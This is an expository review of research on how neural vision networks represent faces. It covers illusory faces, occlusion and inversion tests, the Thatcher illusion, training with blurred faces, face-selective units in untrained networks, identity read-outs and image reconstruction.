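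In the network trained only on object categories, illusory faces were closer to real faces than to objects through the first 11 of 15 layers, and became closer to objects only near the end. In the dual-task network, they were closer to objects from layer 5. Some of the early resemblance to real faces came from simple image properties, because it shrank when the researchers matched the pictures for these. But the pattern fits a network that groups face-like things together coarsely and, without training on individual people, separates real faces from illusory ones only in its late layers.

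To find out which parts of an illusory face mattered, Gupta and Dobs gave each network a new classifier with two answers, "face" and "object". They kept the convolutional layers frozen and trained the later layers on 1,000 faces and 1,000 objects. Then they covered each region of a picture in turn and recorded how the answer changed. The table gives the average share of each region that supported "face", with the share that supported "object" in brackets. For the dual-task network, Gupta and Dobs report only that the shares for "object" were much lower.

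| Training task | "Eyes" | "Mouth" | Whole face area |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and object categories | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Object categories only | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.64 (0.37) | 0.54 (0.43) |
| Object categories and one face label | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.30) | 0.58 (0.41) |
| People and one object label | 0.48 (0.53) | 0.63 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| People only | 0.46 (0.52) | 0.49 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.49) |

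Gupta and Dobs conclude that only the dual-task network relied on face-like features such as eyes. This holds for eyes, which earlier work suggests are the most important part of the face for people, but less so for facial features in general, because the network trained only on object categories used whatever looked like a mouth.

The most informative comparison is between the first and third rows. Those two networks had the same architecture and the same training photographs, including the same faces, but one was trained to tell people apart and the other only to detect that a face was present. Seeing many faces was evidently not enough to make a network rely on the eyes, but learning to distinguish them was, provided the network also learned object categories. The need explanation predicts this result, which counts against the limited-capacity explanation, at least for features this coarse.

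These results call for caution because the experiment used one network per task and 32 illusory faces, and even the object-only network had received some training on faces before the occlusion test. The test also examined isolated parts more than their arrangement. It showed that covering the "eyes" mattered, but not whether they had to be above the "mouth".

### Arrangement or round shapes?

In the eight label-free networks of Janini and Cichy, face units consistently responded more to illusory faces and animal faces than to matched objects. But face units responded more to line drawings of faces than to objects in only one network, and more to the objects in four. For pictures of eyes alone, they responded more to the eyes in four networks and more to the objects in three.

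Line drawings show the layout of a face without shading or skin, so these units seem to need more than layout. The person detector in InceptionV1 similarly hardly responds to drawings. The units also responded more strongly to round objects than to angular ones, and to curvy textures than to rectilinear ones. Some of their stronger response to illusory faces might therefore come from round shapes anywhere in the picture, much as local features drive the responses of monkey face neurons to such images.

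Shuffling a picture is a good control because it removes the arrangement but keeps the colours and much of the texture. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) cut face-like regions of photographs into an 8 by 8 grid and rearranged the tiles. Their models and question differ from those of Gupta and Dobs. They tested six existing transformer-based models, most of them trained on images with text, and asked whether a model's answer "human" depends on a face-like arrangement. They did not vary the training or examine hidden units.

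The main test used 400 regions in which people saw a non-human face. LLaVA-1.5 labelled 59% of the intact regions "human" but only 25% of the shuffled ones, so the arrangement affected its answers. Qwen2-VL labelled 51% of the intact regions "human", along with 59% of the shuffled ones and every patch of plain colour. A transformer trained on ImageNet, the closest of the six models to an object-trained CNN, did so for 5% of the intact regions and 8.5% of the shuffled ones. Rewording the categories could create or remove a model's tendency to label intact regions "human" more often than shuffled ones.

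These percentages don't apply to CNNs, but CNN studies need the same control. Zhao and colleagues compared illusory faces with ordinary objects, not with shuffled versions of the same pictures, so the extra 7 to 14 percentage points in their ImageNet-trained networks are an upper estimate of the effect of coarse arrangement.

### Upside-down faces

Turning a face upside down keeps all its parts and their spacing but puts the mouth above the eyes. People find it much harder to recognize individuals this way. In the five ImageNet-trained networks that Zhao and colleagues tested, turning faces upside down lowered the average probability of the answer "face" by 5 to 8 percentage points, but the corresponding probability for objects did not fall.

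Zhao and colleagues take this small drop as evidence that the networks are sensitive to facial configuration. The test can't establish that, because the drop could come from coarse arrangement or even from isolated parts. The two-spot unit would also respond less to an upside-down face, because the dark spots would now be below the patch. A filter for a single upright eye would respond less too, since turning the face also turns the eye.

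Gupta and Dobs cite earlier work in which the inversion effect appeared in networks trained to identify people but not in networks trained on objects. The two findings may be compatible, because the earlier work was about telling individuals apart, while Zhao and colleagues only asked whether a picture contained a face. An upside-down face could slightly disrupt a crude detector even if the network has nothing like human sensitivity to individual faces.

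### The Thatcher illusion

A stricter test of configuration turns the eyes and mouth upside down and leaves the rest of the face as it was. The altered face looks grotesque when upright, but almost normal when the whole picture is upside down. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, made this illusion, named after Margaret Thatcher, into a measurement for each layer of a network:

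T = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

Here d_upright is the distance between the layer's activations for the normal and the altered face when both are upright, and d_inverted is the same distance when both are upside down. For human perception, T is positive.

A layer that detects only isolated parts should have a T of about zero. In the upright pair, one face has upright eyes and the other has inverted eyes. The upside-down pair has the same contrast reversed, so the two distances should be about equal. Detecting dark patches alone would not produce a positive T either, because an eye turned in place still leaves a dark patch there. T becomes clearly positive only if the layer combines the shape of a part with its surroundings. The surroundings needn't be the whole face, and an eye with its brow might be enough.

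Jacob and colleagues calculated T for 20 pairs of faces in three networks with similar architectures. In VGG-16 trained on objects, T was positive in the fourth and fifth groups of convolutional layers and at the start of the fully connected layers, but slightly negative at the end. In VGG-Face, trained to recognize people, T rose steadily and stayed high. An untrained VGG-16 showed no effect.

Training on objects therefore seems to make the network's middle layers somewhat sensitive to facial configuration, but the last layers lose this sensitivity. Jacob and colleagues suggest that properties that appear and then disappear in this way may be useful for intermediate steps but not for the final classification. The result gives some support to the artefact explanation, since a layer could still represent configuration even if its units' preferred images look like blobs. The effect is much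 stronger in VGG-Face, which has a similar architecture but is trained to identify people, and this fits the need explanation.

### Rearranged parts and changed spacing

The best-known scrambling experiments used animals and other objects instead of faces. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) concluded that networks trained on objects encode local pieces of an outline but not how the pieces fit together. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes one of the tests behind this view, in which researchers took silhouettes that networks had classified correctly and scrambled their parts. This destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges.

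In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) likewise disrupted the arrangement of animal silhouettes while preserving their local features, and called the results "Frankensteins". According to *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (York University, 2022), the Frankensteins confused people but not the networks, and changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not lead to configural processing.

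These experiments test whether a face's parts must be in the right places, as both coarse arrangement and configuration require. If networks treat faces as they treat silhouettes, a face unit might respond almost as strongly to a portrait with the mouth on the forehead. But the silhouette results may not apply to faces, because silhouettes lack internal features such as the eyes and nose, which give a face its layout. The connections that Olah and colleagues traced in InceptionV1 do specify where the parts of a dog's head go. The silhouette and InceptionV1 findings could both hold if intermediate layers represent arrangement but the final classification hardly depends on it, as the results on the Thatcher illusion also suggest.

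Later work treats sensitivity to arrangement as a matter of degree. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) scored 86 pretrained models on it, comparing other architectures and kinds of training with object-trained AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. It also tested whether making a network rely more on shape than on texture is enough to produce this sensitivity. A network could rely entirely on shape and still be insensitive to arrangement if it used only small pieces of outline.

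The changes relevant to identity detail are much smaller. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) edited photographs of 48 women. They moved the eyes closer together or farther apart, moved the mouth up or down, or replaced the eyes or mouth with another woman's. They then compared opposite versions of the same face, such as those with close-set and wide-set eyes.

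Swapping parts of a face and changing their spacing both affected the two CNNs that Strehle and colleagues tested, but changing the spacing had the larger effect, partly because it altered more of the picture. To check this, they made the same comparison on the raw pixels. Differences in spacing were larger in the networks' representations than in the pixels, while differences between swapped parts were about the same in both, so the networks were amplifying information about spacing in particular.

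Both networks had learned to identify people, so the experiment shows that CNNs can represent this level of detail when their training requires it. It did not include a network trained on objects, so it does not show how much of this sensitivity would come from training on ImageNet alone.

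## How much object recognition needs faces

One possible explanation for why networks lack face detail is that they can name objects without it. Researchers can test this by hiding faces in the training photographs, or by removing photographs that contain faces, and measuring any loss in object recognition accuracy.

### Faces in the ImageNet photographs

To find the faces in ImageNet so they could hide them, Yang and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on all 1,431,093 photographs in the challenge set and paid crowd workers to correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 photographs, or 17% of the photographs in the set.

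Faces are much more common in some categories than in others. They appear in 97.5% of the photographs labelled "bridegroom" and 0.1% of those labelled "rock beauty", a fish. About 59% of clothing photographs contain a face, compared with 48% of musical instrument photographs and fewer than 2% of bird or insect photographs. A face is therefore a useful hint that a photograph shows clothing or an instrument, but it doesn't help distinguish a flute from a harmonica.

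After the corrections, 20 boxes were still wrong in a check of 500 photographs from ten mammal categories, generally because the detector had mistaken an animal's face for a person's. The experiment therefore hid a few animal faces as well, but left most dogs, cats and monkeys visible.

### Training with blurred or covered faces

Yang and colleagues then trained fifteen CNNs on three versions of ImageNet: the original photographs, copies with blurred faces, and copies with a grey rectangle over each face. They trained every network three times on each version and tested it on photographs altered in the same way. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of photographs for which the network ranks the correct label first, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which it ranks the correct label among its first five.

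| Network and measure | Original | Blurred | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 networks, top-1 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Average of 15 networks, top-5 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| AlexNet, top-1 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 55.5 |
| VGG16, top-1 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| ResNet152, top-1 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 77.0 |

The averages include many photographs without faces, so they understate the effect on photographs with faces. If the whole loss came from the 17% of photographs with faces, top-1 accuracy on those fell by about four percentage points when the faces were blurred and five when they were covered. The networks could still classify most of these photographs.

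The blur in this experiment was much stronger than a moderate blur, which would remove eyelids and nostrils but leave dark patches where the eyes were. A network trained on moderately blurred pictures would have the coarse arrangement of a face without its detail. The radius used here was a tenth of the diagonal of the largest face box in the photograph, or about 16 pixels for a box 100 pixels wide and 130 high. If the radius is the standard deviation of the blur, as in common image software, a pattern as wide as the face keeps 59% of its contrast, but a pattern that repeats every 45 pixels, roughly the distance between the eyes, keeps only 7%.

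Only a skin-coloured oval remains, with at most a faint trace of eyes, much like the blob in auduno's picture. Smaller faces in the same photograph lose even more detail. The experiment therefore compares sharp faces with blobs and grey rectangles, and gives little information about the levels of detail in between.

Blurring faces caused about two thirds as much loss in top-1 accuracy as covering them did. If networks needed only the blob, blurring should have caused almost no loss compared with covering. The result seems to show that sharp faces help object recognition slightly more than blobs do, but the categories with the largest losses suggest another reason for the drop.

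### Objects hidden along with the face

A harmonica player holds the instrument against the mouth, so blurring the face also blurs part of the harmonica. Yang and colleagues measured how much of each object the face boxes covered and how much blurring lowered top-5 accuracy.

| Category | Share of the object inside face boxes | Loss in top-5 accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica | 29.1% | 8.9 |
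| Mask | 24.8% | 8.7 |
| Snorkel | 30.5% | 6.0 |

Across all 1,000 categories, the correlation between the overlap and the loss was 0.46. A network may fail to recognize a blurred harmonica because the blur hides the harmonica rather than because it hides the face, so these losses overstate the value of faces. The blurring also extended a little beyond the original boxes, which would hide more of nearby objects.

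Two networks trained on slightly different pictures can also classify images differently for reasons unrelated to faces. With blurred training photographs, top-1 accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most photographs of either breed contain no human face. The two breeds look so similar that the networks trained on blurred photographs simply assigned the husky label more often. Top-5 accuracy for each breed changed by less than half a point.

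Third, blurring or covering a face doesn't hide the presence of a person, which could make faces seem less useful than they are. A blurred oval still sits above shoulders, and a grey rectangle may be an even clearer sign of a person, because it appears only where the annotators marked a face. A network trained on covered faces could learn to use the rectangle in place of the face. The small loss is therefore good evidence that most labels don't require facial detail, but weaker evidence that they don't require face detection.

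### A cue can be learned without being necessary

A network may learn to detect faces even if it could recognize objects nearly as well without them. Suppose a network can recognize a bow tie from the tie itself in 90 of 100 photographs, from the face above it in 80, and from either cue alone in 75. Using both cues, it recognizes 90 + 80 − 75 = 95 bow ties. A network trained without faces still recognizes 90, only five fewer, although the first network could use the face in 80 photographs.

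Retraining a network with faces hidden therefore measures what faces add to the other cues. To measure how much an ordinary network uses faces, one has to hide them after it has trained with them visible. Yang and colleagues did this with 24 networks from the PyTorch software library. The networks' top-5 accuracy averaged 90.7% on the original photographs, 89.9% with blurred faces and 89.6% with grey rectangles over the faces.

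These losses of 0.8 and 1.1 points are larger than the fifteen retrained networks' losses of 0.5 and 0.7 points. One would expect this if ordinary networks use faces to some extent but can learn to rely on other cues. However, unfamiliar patches can also cause errors. Blue rectangles hid exactly the same faces as the grey ones but lowered accuracy to 89.2%, so some of the loss must come from the patch itself.

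Yang and colleagues say the PyTorch networks were trained on the original photographs, so the networks in the first experiment by Zhao and colleagues were almost certainly trained on unblurred faces.

### Pretraining for tasks about people

Naming objects may not require facial detail, but other tasks do. If training on sharp faces gives a network better facial features, those features should help it learn such tasks later. Yang and colleagues tested this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for attributes such as smiling and wearing glasses. They took networks trained on each version of ImageNet, replaced the output layer and continued training on 5,000 portraits. They scored the networks by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network ranks portraits with an attribute above those without it.

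Across all eight networks tested, the average score was 53.1 after training on ImageNet with original faces, 53.6 with blurred faces and 53.8 with covered faces, compared with 45.2 without training on ImageNet. AlexNet scored lower with blurred faces than with original faces (50.7 versus 55.5), but ResNet34 scored slightly higher (56.5 versus 55.6).

The scores varied a lot for reasons largely unrelated to faces. ResNet50 did worse after training on the original ImageNet (42.8) than without it (48.7). Excluding ResNet50, the average score is 54.6 for original faces and 54.0 for blurred ones. AlexNet also did better with covered faces (52.5) than with blurred ones, which is hard to explain if missing facial information caused its drop in score.

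Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks learn only low-level features from ImageNet, none of them specific to faces, and then learn facial features from the portraits. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the networks' final scores reflect both stages of training.

Removing people altogether gives a similar result. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without the photographs in which they detected people or body parts. After further training to find people in new photographs, the network reached a precision of 54.6, compared with 54.9 for a network first trained on all of ImageNet. On a task that matches each part of a person in a photograph to a body model, the two networks scored 64.2 and 64.4. A network that started with random weights failed to learn this second task. Training on ImageNet therefore helped with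 tasks about people, but the people in its photographs contributed little.

However, when a network was trained with labels on photographs without people, the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier using its features fell from 76.3% to 69.1%. This 7.2-point loss is much larger than the loss from blurring faces, but Asano and colleagues had removed at least 17% of the photographs, including nearly all those of bridegrooms. The loss was only 1.9 points when they trained the same kind of network without labels, so the missing examples of particular categories probably explain much of the larger loss.

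Faces matter much more when the task concerns the face itself. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) trained networks for several tasks on altered photographs and tested them on unaltered ones. One task was to mark points on people's bodies, including their eyes and noses. Blurring the faces in the training photographs lowered precision from 65.2 to 53.5, and covering them lowered it to 52.0.

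When an image generator replaced each face with an invented one, precision recovered to 60.6. The new faces had the parts needed for the task but not the identities of the people photographed, so the network mostly relied on the arrangement of facial features, or at least on recognizable parts, rather than the details of a particular person's face.

In street scenes, by contrast, blurring faces hardly changed how well a network could outline people (35.0 against 34.9). A person's body usually provides enough information for that. Many of the people also had no visible face to blur. A detector found faces on only 4,456 of the 17,919 people, compared with 95,295 of 149,813 in the photographs for the body-point task.

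### Networks trained without faces

A network trained without human faces can show which of its responses to faces come from general features. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived of Face Experience* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a network. The researchers removed ImageNet photographs that showed human or other primate faces, or artwork with human-like faces. They screened the photographs with a face detector, and two people then checked them. They also dropped categories with too few photographs left. An AlexNet trained on the remaining 662,619 photographs in 736 categories named objects with normal accuracy.

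They then replaced the layers after the last convolutional layer with a new classifier and trained it to recognize 204 kinds of object and one category of faces. The network without face experience classified 86.5% of faces correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary AlexNet. When another classifier was trained to distinguish 133 people, the network without face experience did slightly better (69.3% correct against 65.9%, where guessing would give less than 1%). A ResNet-18 trained without faces also detected faces slightly less well than an ordinary one (92.9% against 96.0%) but distinguished people better (65.3% against 59.8%).

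Xu and colleagues explain this by how the networks group images. In the ordinary AlexNet, activations for faces were more similar to one another, and less similar to those for other objects, than in the network trained without faces. This makes faces easier to detect but may make two people harder to tell apart. The result fits well with the idea that networks learn what their task needs. Detecting a person sometimes helps classify ImageNet images, but recognizing who it is hardly ever does, and training on ImageNet's faces improved only detection.

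The new classifier could have learned much of the task itself, so the 69.3% does not mean that the network had already learned to represent individual people. The classifier had two layers, the first with about 177 million weights, and it trained on 250 photographs of each person. The study does not include an untrained AlexNet with the same classifier, which would have been a useful comparison.

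The networks differed more clearly in their individual channels. In the last convolutional layer, Xu and colleagues found two face-selective channels in the network without face experience and four in the ordinary one. On average, the two channels in the network without face experience responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, and the four in the ordinary network responded 3.63 times as strongly. The strongest face channels in the ordinary network also responded more to upright than to inverted faces, but those in the other network did not.

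An AlexNet trained without faces named objects about as well as an ordinary one, so the ordinary network can develop much stronger face channels than it needs for naming objects. But the ordinary network also trained on about twice as many photographs, which could explain part of the difference in face channels. The network without human faces probably still trained on many photographs of dogs and cats, because the screening covered only humans, primates and human-like artwork.

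In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained five kinds of CNN on Caltech-256 without people, either with or without its 48 animal categories. After they retrained the last layer to separate faces from objects, the networks trained without animals were on average only three percentage points less accurate than those trained with them.

That result may overstate how well the networks detected faces. The networks trained without animals also labelled 24% to 41% of ordinary object photographs from another collection as faces, more than three times the rate for the ImageNet-trained networks. The objects used to retrain the last layer again came from Caltech-256, while the faces came from elsewhere, so the networks may have partly learned to separate familiar kinds of photograph from unfamiliar ones.

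### Face units in untrained networks

Some face selectivity requires no training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave 100 copies of AlexNet random weights and showed them greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, and called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more strongly to faces than to each of the other five categories.

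| Convolutional layer | Face-selective units in untrained AlexNet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 0.047% |
| 3 | 0.491% |
| 4 | 0.534% |
| 5 | 0.579% |

In the fifth layer, about 250 of 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to other objects. The significance threshold was 0.001, so chance alone should make fewer than 0.05% of units pass. The share that passed was no higher than this in the first two layers, but about ten times as high in the later ones. The units that passed also responded more to faces than to other objects in four new sets of pictures.

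A unit with random weights prefers some patterns to others. If all the pictures in a category have a similar layout, a unit that responds to one of them will tend to respond to the rest. Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 ImageNet categories and found evidence for this. Only 39 had any selective units, and categories whose pictures produced more similar activations tended to have more. Objects other than faces can also have selective units. In the samples the researchers used to make preferred images, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns.

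Two methods produced the preferred images. The first showed a unit 2,500 pictures of soft light and dark spots in random positions, then added the pictures together, giving more weight to those that produced stronger responses. It repeated this 100 times, each time adding new spots to the previous result. The second combined a genetic algorithm with an image generator, as other researchers had done with monkey neurons. Both methods produced pictures with a face-like arrangement, and these resembled the average of the face photographs more than pictures made for units that preferred other things did.

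These pictures can't show that an untrained unit responds to facial detail. Images made from soft spots naturally look blob-like, while the generator had trained on ImageNet and could have supplied some of the face itself. The researchers also measured resemblance using the same 200 face photographs they had used to choose the units, which would favour a match.

Still, the units responded to the arrangement of facial features. They responded no more strongly to scrambled photographs of faces than to other objects, and less strongly to upside-down faces than to upright ones. An inversion effect can therefore appear without learning. The Thatcher illusion may be a better test of what training adds, because Jacob and colleagues found no sign of it in an untrained VGG-16.

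After training on the original ImageNet, the face units were on average less selective than in the untrained networks. Training on 500 categories without recognizable faces also made them less selective and disrupted the face-like arrangement in their preferred images. Selectivity rose only when Baek and colleagues added face photographs to ImageNet and gave them their own label. The need explanation predicts this, because only then did the training task directly reward face detection.

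Baek and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet training weakens face selectivity, while Xu and colleagues found strongly face-selective channels in an ordinary AlexNet. Both results could be true because the groups measured selectivity differently. Xu and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions and compared faces with 204 categories in colour photographs, while Baek and colleagues compared single positions using grey pictures of similar size and placement. A network could develop a few strongly selective channels during training while many weakly selective units lose their preference.

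A face-selective unit in a trained network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network learned anything about faces. Researchers need to compare it with units in an untrained copy of the same network, using the same pictures and the same criterion. Janini and Cichy made this comparison, and the face preferences of their untrained network did not carry over to new sets of pictures. The outcome evidently depends on the network, the pictures and the definition of a face-selective unit. Zhao and colleagues' counts of face units would be more informative alongside counts from an untrained network.

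### How little information face detection requires

People can detect faces in pictures too coarse to show any facial feature clearly. In *Detecting Faces in Impoverished Images* (Torralba and Sinha, 2001), ten people judged whether each of 200 blurred grey pictures showed a face. The 100 non-faces were hard to reject because 75 of them were patterns that a face-detection program had mistaken for faces. The faces extended only from the middle of the forehead to just below the mouth, so people could not use the outline of the head.

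Torralba and Sinha measured the remaining detail as the number of cycles, or pairs of light and dark stripes, that would fit between the eyes. With 3.9 cycles, people recognized 96% of the faces as faces and wrongly accepted 6% of the program's mistakes. With two cycles, they recognized 90% of the faces but accepted 19% of the mistakes. Two cycles between the eyes correspond to three across the whole face, which a picture six pixels wide can just represent. Early computer systems needed somewhat more detail and typically worked with windows about 20 pixels wide.

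At this resolution, the pattern of light and dark matters more than the shapes of the parts. Turning the pictures into photographic negatives made faces much harder to detect, more so than turning them upside down. A negative keeps every feature in place but reverses the differences in brightness, so the eyes become lighter than the forehead. Sinha's model relies on such differences, so it would also fail on a negative. To detect faces in negatives, people needed enough resolution to make out individual features.

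However, a very crude picture can still contain some of the information that distinguishes one person from another. Torralba and Sinha cite earlier experiments in which people recognized about 95% of familiar faces in pictures made of 16 by 16 blocks. A face only six pixels across contains far less of this information.

People need even less facial detail when they can see the surroundings. When Torralba and Sinha showed an area three times as wide and as high, a different group of ten people could reliably detect faces at a resolution of 0.87 cycles between the eyes. The eyes, nose and mouth were barely distinguishable at that resolution, and the backgrounds differed from picture to picture, so the researchers concluded that people were using the outline of the head. If a network can use the same information, a plain oval above a collar may be enough for it to detect a person.

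## How much face detail the networks carry and can hold

A network may detect people from little more than an oval above a collar and still compute facial details that its labels don't require. Researchers can look for those details by examining the activations of a whole layer instead of one unit at a time. If the details are missing there too, training the same architecture to tell individual people apart can show whether it is capable of representing them.

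### Identity in networks that never had to learn it

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained one VGG16 to sort photographs into object categories and another to recognize people, using the same categories and people as Gupta and Dobs did later. When they froze the networks and tested each on the other's task, both did poorly. The networks had the same architecture, so the difference in what they could do must come from the training.

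A network trained on objects can still distinguish faces, though poorly. In *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a VGG-16 trained on objects reached a validation accuracy of 65.4% after some further training on a new set of faces and objects. Turning the pictures upside down lowered its accuracy, but no more for faces than for objects. The network apparently distinguished people with the same general-purpose features that it used for everything else. In people, inversion impairs recognition much more for faces than for objects, and *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) found many such signatures of human face perception in CNNs trained on faces.

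General-purpose features also carry some information about expression. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that in untrained networks, neither identity nor expression became easier to recognize from layer to layer, but networks trained to recognize scenes did transfer to both tasks. Recognizing scenes depends even less on facial expression than recognizing objects does.

Newer networks with broader training carry considerably more face detail. Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025), in *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space*, tested four large transformers before any training on faces. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is a standard test in which a network judges whether two photographs show the same person, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. CP-LFW is a harder version in which the two photographs differ in pose.

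| Network | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | LFW | CP-LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 89.9% | 88.8% | 67.0% |
| AIMv2 | 80.1% | 87.6% | 67.8% |
| CLIP | 79.0% | 96.9% | 79.3% |
| DINOv3 | 78.0% | 85.4% | 62.7% |

CLIP is far ahead on faces despite being eleven points behind EVA-02 on objects, so facial detail does not come automatically with better object recognition. CLIP learned from captions, which often name the people in a photograph, so its lead on faces is what the need explanation predicts. But the four networks also differ in their training data and methods, so the captions may not be the whole reason.

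### How much of that identity is in the face

An accuracy of 97% on balanced pairs can overstate how well a network would do on a stricter test. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) set each network's threshold so that it wrongly accepted only one in 10,000 pairs of different people, then counted how many pairs of the same person it accepted. On tightly cropped LFW faces, a CLIP model accepted 63.5% of the same-person pairs, while ArcFace, a network trained only on faces, accepted 98.9%.

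The two results for CLIP are compatible. If the similarity scores for matching and non-matching pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a network that classifies about 97% of pairs correctly in a balanced set accepts only about half of the matching pairs at the one-in-10,000 threshold. On another collection of tightly cropped faces, the share of matching pairs accepted by the CLIP model fell to 30.9%, while ArcFace's was 98.7%.

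The general networks also use information from outside the face. Sony and colleagues widened the crop from 112 to 250 pixels, which brought in ears, hair, shoulders and background. CLIP's share rose from 63.5% to 70.7%, and that of OpenCLIP, a related network, rose from 65.0% to 81.7%. ArcFace's fell to 32.9% because it had learned from tight crops. A read-out that identifies people from ordinary photographs may therefore rely partly on hairstyles.

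These tests compare activations directly, without training a read-out, so they can miss information that the activations contain. Suppose a layer has two values, one that varies by about 10 with lighting and clothing and another that varies by about 1 with the shape of the face. The distance between two photographs will depend almost entirely on the first value, but a linear read-out can ignore that value and recover the second. The low acceptance rates therefore show that identity is not prominent in CLIP's activations, but they don't show that it is absent.

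General networks may even carry some information that face-trained networks lack. Sony and colleagues averaged the scores of BLIP2, a general image-and-text network, with those of AdaFace, another face-trained network, on IJB-B, a more difficult set of photographs. At a threshold of one false match in a million, the share of accepted pairs rose from 72.6% to 83.3%.

Facial parts are much easier to find than identity. *Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) matched patches of one person's face to the patches with the most similar activations on another person's. In DINOv3, which was trained without labels, 83% of the matches were in the correct region, compared with 23% for random matching. With activations from one layer, 97% of the matches for noses and 92% for mouths were correct.

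CLIP scored only 68% overall. On brows, eyes, noses and mouths alone, it was 25 points behind DINOv3, but this gap almost vanished when the search was confined to the correct region. The paper concludes that CLIP represents the layout of a face but is worse at recognizing which part is which. DINOv3 has the opposite strengths, with well-defined facial parts but the worst identity scores in the table. A network can evidently represent one level of face structure well and another poorly, so a good read-out at one level is weak evidence of a good one at the next.

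None of these four networks is an ImageNet-trained CNN of the kind auduno visualized. There is less evidence about those CNNs, and it suggests that they carry some identity detail, though it is weak.

### Rebuilding a photograph from its activations

A read-out answers one question at a time, such as whose face it is. Reconstruction tries to recover the whole picture. Where feature visualization looks for an image that excites one unit, reconstruction looks for an image that reproduces all of a layer's activations for a given photograph x₀:

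x* = argmin ( ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x) )

Here Φ(x) is the list of activations, "argmin" means the image that makes the expression smallest, and R is again a penalty for unnatural images, with strength λ. Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced this approach for CNNs in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015). In a network like AlexNet, images reconstructed from the early layers were nearly photographic copies of the original. Those from later convolutional layers were fuzzier, and those from the fully connected layers contained parts like the original's, but not necessarily in the same places.

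The layer sizes suggest why the big loss comes at the sixth layer. In Yosinski's network, the input has 154,587 values, the fifth convolutional layer has 43,264 activations, and the sixth layer has only 4,096. A face 60 pixels wide covers about 12 of the fifth layer's 169 positions. Each position has 256 channels, so about 3,000 numbers cover the face, more than enough to describe the shape of an eyelid. In the sixth layer, 4,096 numbers have to represent the face and the rest of the picture, and none of them corresponds to a fixed position.

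A convolutional layer can preserve an eyelid without having any feature for eyelids, just as a photocopy can. A faithful reconstruction from an early layer therefore shows only that the detail has survived to that layer, not that the network has learned anything about faces.

Dosovitskiy and Brox, in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2016), trained a second network, a decoder, to do the reconstruction in a single pass. The decoder D learns from many photographs to make the average squared error as small as possible:

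D* = argmin E ‖x − D(Φ(x))‖²

The decoder's best possible answer is the average of all the photographs that produce the same activations. If half of them have an eyelid in row 40 and half in row 42, the decoder draws a faint line in both rows. The blur in auduno's pictures came from smoothing by the method itself, but a well-trained decoder produces blur where the activations don't determine the picture. Even so, Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and the rough arrangement of objects from the last layers of AlexNet.

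However, like the generators used in feature visualization, a decoder can add eyes that the activations never specified. Some decoders average over photographs, which makes these eyes blurry. Others learn to make their output look realistic as well as accurate, so they produce one sharp, plausible face, which may not be the face of anyone in the photograph.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues generated their preferred images with a decoder of this realistic kind, trained on the sixth layer of an AlexNet-like network, and it drew faces badly. The sixth layer may have given it too little facial detail to learn from, or ImageNet may have contained too few large faces for it to learn to draw them. Comparing its reconstructions of faces with its reconstructions of dogs' heads would be a first step towards finding out which.

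### Three details in two units

A layer can carry a detail that appears in none of its units' preferred images. Take an invented layer with two units and three facial details: a long nose (n), wide-set eyes (e) and heavy brows (b). Each is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the units may have negative activations:

a₁ = n − 0.5e − 0.5b

a₂ = 0.87e − 0.87b

The preferred image of the first unit has a long nose and neither of the other details. That of the second has wide-set eyes and no heavy brows. Heavy brows appear in neither picture, yet a read-out can find them:

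b = max(0, −0.5a₁ − 0.87a₂)

This gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, to within rounding, for a face with only heavy brows, and 0 for a face with only a long nose or only wide-set eyes. The layer therefore carries information about brows, although someone looking at the two pictures would conclude that it ignores them.

The trick is less accurate when a face has more than one of the details. For a face with both heavy brows and a long nose, the read-out gives only 0.5, and with all three details present, both units fall to 0, as if there were none. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this kind of packing, called superposition, in small artificial networks. The networks represented more features than they had units once the features became sparse, meaning that each was rarely present. In one experiment, the most important features tended to get their own units, while the less important ones shared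 units.

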